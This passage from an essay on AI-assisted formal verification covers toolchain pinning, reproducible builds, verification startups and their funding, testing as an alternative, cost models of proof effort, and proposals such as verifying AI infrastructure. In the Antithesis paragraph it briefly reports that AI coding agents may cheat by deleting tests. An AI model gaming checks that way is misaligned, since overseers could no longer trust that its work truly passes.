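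Developers can pin the verifier, solver and libraries to exact versions. A Lean project, for instance, names its version of Lean in its `lean-toolchain` file. Pinning prevents an unexpected solver upgrade from breaking proofs, but it also preserves old soundness bugs. A project that still uses a Lean version from before 28 July 2026 has the kernel that accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Recipients can avoid this problem by exporting the proofs and rechecking them with a current kernel. For solver-based tools, they need a solver that writes out its proofs.

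The project then has to rerun the check on every change before merging it into the main version. Checking each developer's work separately is not enough. Zhou and colleagues point out that two changes can each pass and still cause an unstable proof to fail once the project combines them.

The last step is to connect the source code to the program that users install. In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. An outsider can check the proofs, build the program and compare the result with the published download. A match shows that the download came from the verified source, but not that the compiler translated the source correctly.

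Verified code sometimes passes through another tool before it is deployed. For example, Amazon uses SampCert, a verified Lean library that adds random noise to statistics to protect people's privacy, in a cloud service. According to Lean's developers, a special extractor produces the deployed code, so users have to trust the extractor instead of the Lean compiler. A record for SampCert should therefore name the version of the extractor.

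Proofs about machine code are easier to link to the shipped program, because the theorem concerns the binary itself. They are also more sensitive to change, because a new compiler version can produce different instructions from the same source. Someone then has to repair the part of the proof that deals with those instructions, which has 5.3 million lines in the Signal proof.

### Will cheaper proofs spread verification?

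In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. He argues that most developers avoid it because proofs cost more than the bugs they would prevent. Proving seL4 correct took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or about half a person-day per line. If AI makes proofs far cheaper, many more programs will be worth verifying. AI also increases demand for verification, because people would no longer have to review AI-written code that comes with a proof. Kleppmann acknowledges that specifications will remain difficult, but writing one is much quicker than writing a proof by hand. His post does not promote a verification product.

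The results of 2026 support his forecast about the cost of proofs. They weaken his claim that it is virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past the checker, since the checker accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by the formal verification company Galois, argues that defenders should prove that critical components have no security bugs. Mozilla used AI models to find and fix 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers can use similar models, and they need only one bug that the defenders missed. The Firefox result shows that the problem is urgent, but not that proofs can solve it for a browser, which has many millions of lines of code and no complete specification.

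Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor, told Metz that the methods behind recent AI proofs in mathematics also work for software. Barrett is co-founder and co-chief executive of &Truth, which has raised $70 million to automate verification. The company also employs two people whose work is often cited as evidence. According to Inc. Russia, Ilya Sergey, who verified the safety checker for Move, is &Truth's chief scientist, and Sun, first author on the CryptoProver paper, joined in August.

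Its competitors have raised more. The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) reports that Axiom raised $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. CNA's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* reports that Harmonic's system can now verify chip designs and programs written in C. Nvidia is testing the system, but it is not an independent customer because its venture capital arm has invested in Harmonic.

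#### The case for testing

Will Wilson of Antithesis is sceptical. He cites the flaws that his company's tests found after it had paid for formal verification and, according to Inc. Russia, points out that a proof does not protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes. Antithesis sells a competing approach, which runs a whole system in a simulation, introduces faults and looks for failures. Antithesis (2025) announced a $105 million investment led by one of its customers, the trading firm Jane Street. Antithesis (2026) now offers the same service to AI coding agents, which it says need an independent check because they may cheat, for example by deleting tests.

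Wilson's experience fits the earlier evidence that bugs tend to occur in the specifications and unverified code around a proof. One cannot tell whether the proofs failed or did not cover the flawed code without knowing where the flaws were. Either way, his example is a stronger reason to test verified software than to give up on verification.

Another objection is that ordinary software has no clear definition of correct behaviour. Metz writes that software is much messier than mathematics and that someone must specify a program's behaviour before an AI can prove anything about it. Experts cited by The Indian Express make a similar point about products such as social media services.

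This is a strong objection to proving that a whole application is correct. It is weaker for memory errors, where the tool supplies the specification. It also applies to testing, because someone has to say what the right result is before a test can catch anything subtler than a crash. Antithesis describes its method as property-based testing, which means checking general statements about how a system should behave, and those statements are a kind of specification.

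#### Size and adoption

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* argues that proof effort may grow with the square of a program's size. For a program of n lines and an AI speed-up of s, its model gives

effort = 20 × (n / 10,000)² / s person-years

The seL4 proof took 20 person-years for 10,000 lines of code. If effort grows with the square of code size and AI makes the work ten times faster, verifying the compression library zlib (55,000 lines) would take about 60 person-years, and the database SQLite (156,000 lines) nearly 490. At the same rate of growth, Linux (about 40 million lines) would take 320 million person-years without AI.

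The model, in which proof effort grows with the square of code size, is based on a single project and does not fit SymCrypt well. Under the model, larger codebases would need more proof per line. SymCrypt has twice as much code as seL4 but only a third as much proof per line, probably because cryptographic algorithms are largely independent of one another. The model may fit operating systems and databases better, because their parts depend heavily on each other.

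Verified code may go unused even if its proof is free. Researchers spent ten years developing miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS, but it has seen little use. Programs written for OpenSSL would need rewriting to use miTLS, which offers different functions. Firefox's developers had concerns about the style of the code generated for HACL*. Some programs also lack suitable verification tools. COBOL, which banks and governments still use, has many incompatible versions without precise definitions. AI could help rewrite programs and build tools, but cautious organisations may still refuse to replace software that works.

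Proofs often benefit people other than those who fund or maintain them. OpenSSL's maintainers, for example, would have to maintain the proofs, while everyone who uses the library would benefit. Kleppmann likewise argues that users bear most of the cost of bugs. Cheaper proofs reduce this problem, but someone still has to fund the specification and maintenance.

### Proposals for what to verify first

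*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends that funders start with widely used programs of fewer than 200,000 lines and plan from the beginning how users will adopt the result. Besides zlib and SQLite, its candidates include libcurl, which transfers data for billions of devices, and KVM and Firecracker, which isolate customers from each other on cloud servers. A riskier option is to fund AI research that might make it feasible to verify programs of more than a million lines. According to the essay, the OpenAI Foundation plans to commit up to billions of dollars to resilience work, which includes more than verification.

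Some programmes have already chosen which code to verify, including Signal Shot, a collaboration between Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers. A team at Google is working on unsafe Rust, the parts of a Rust program where the compiler cannot guarantee memory safety. These parts account for about two thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem. The team's tool, Anneal, lets programmers or AI agents write specifications in the comments beside each function. This could make maintenance easier, because a programmer who edits a function will also see its specification.

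AI developers' own systems are another proposed target. Galois wants to build benchmarks for AI-written proofs, use AI to connect today's fragmented tools, and then apply those tools to critical systems, including AI infrastructure. It names no particular AI systems, but gives memory isolation, access control and cryptographic boundaries as examples of critical components. Kathleen Fisher of RAND and Byron Cook of Amazon's cloud division also discuss verification for AI infrastructure and for limits on what agents may do, in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*. Isolation and access control are more promising targets than the AI models themselves, because people can state precisely which program may read which memory or use which key.
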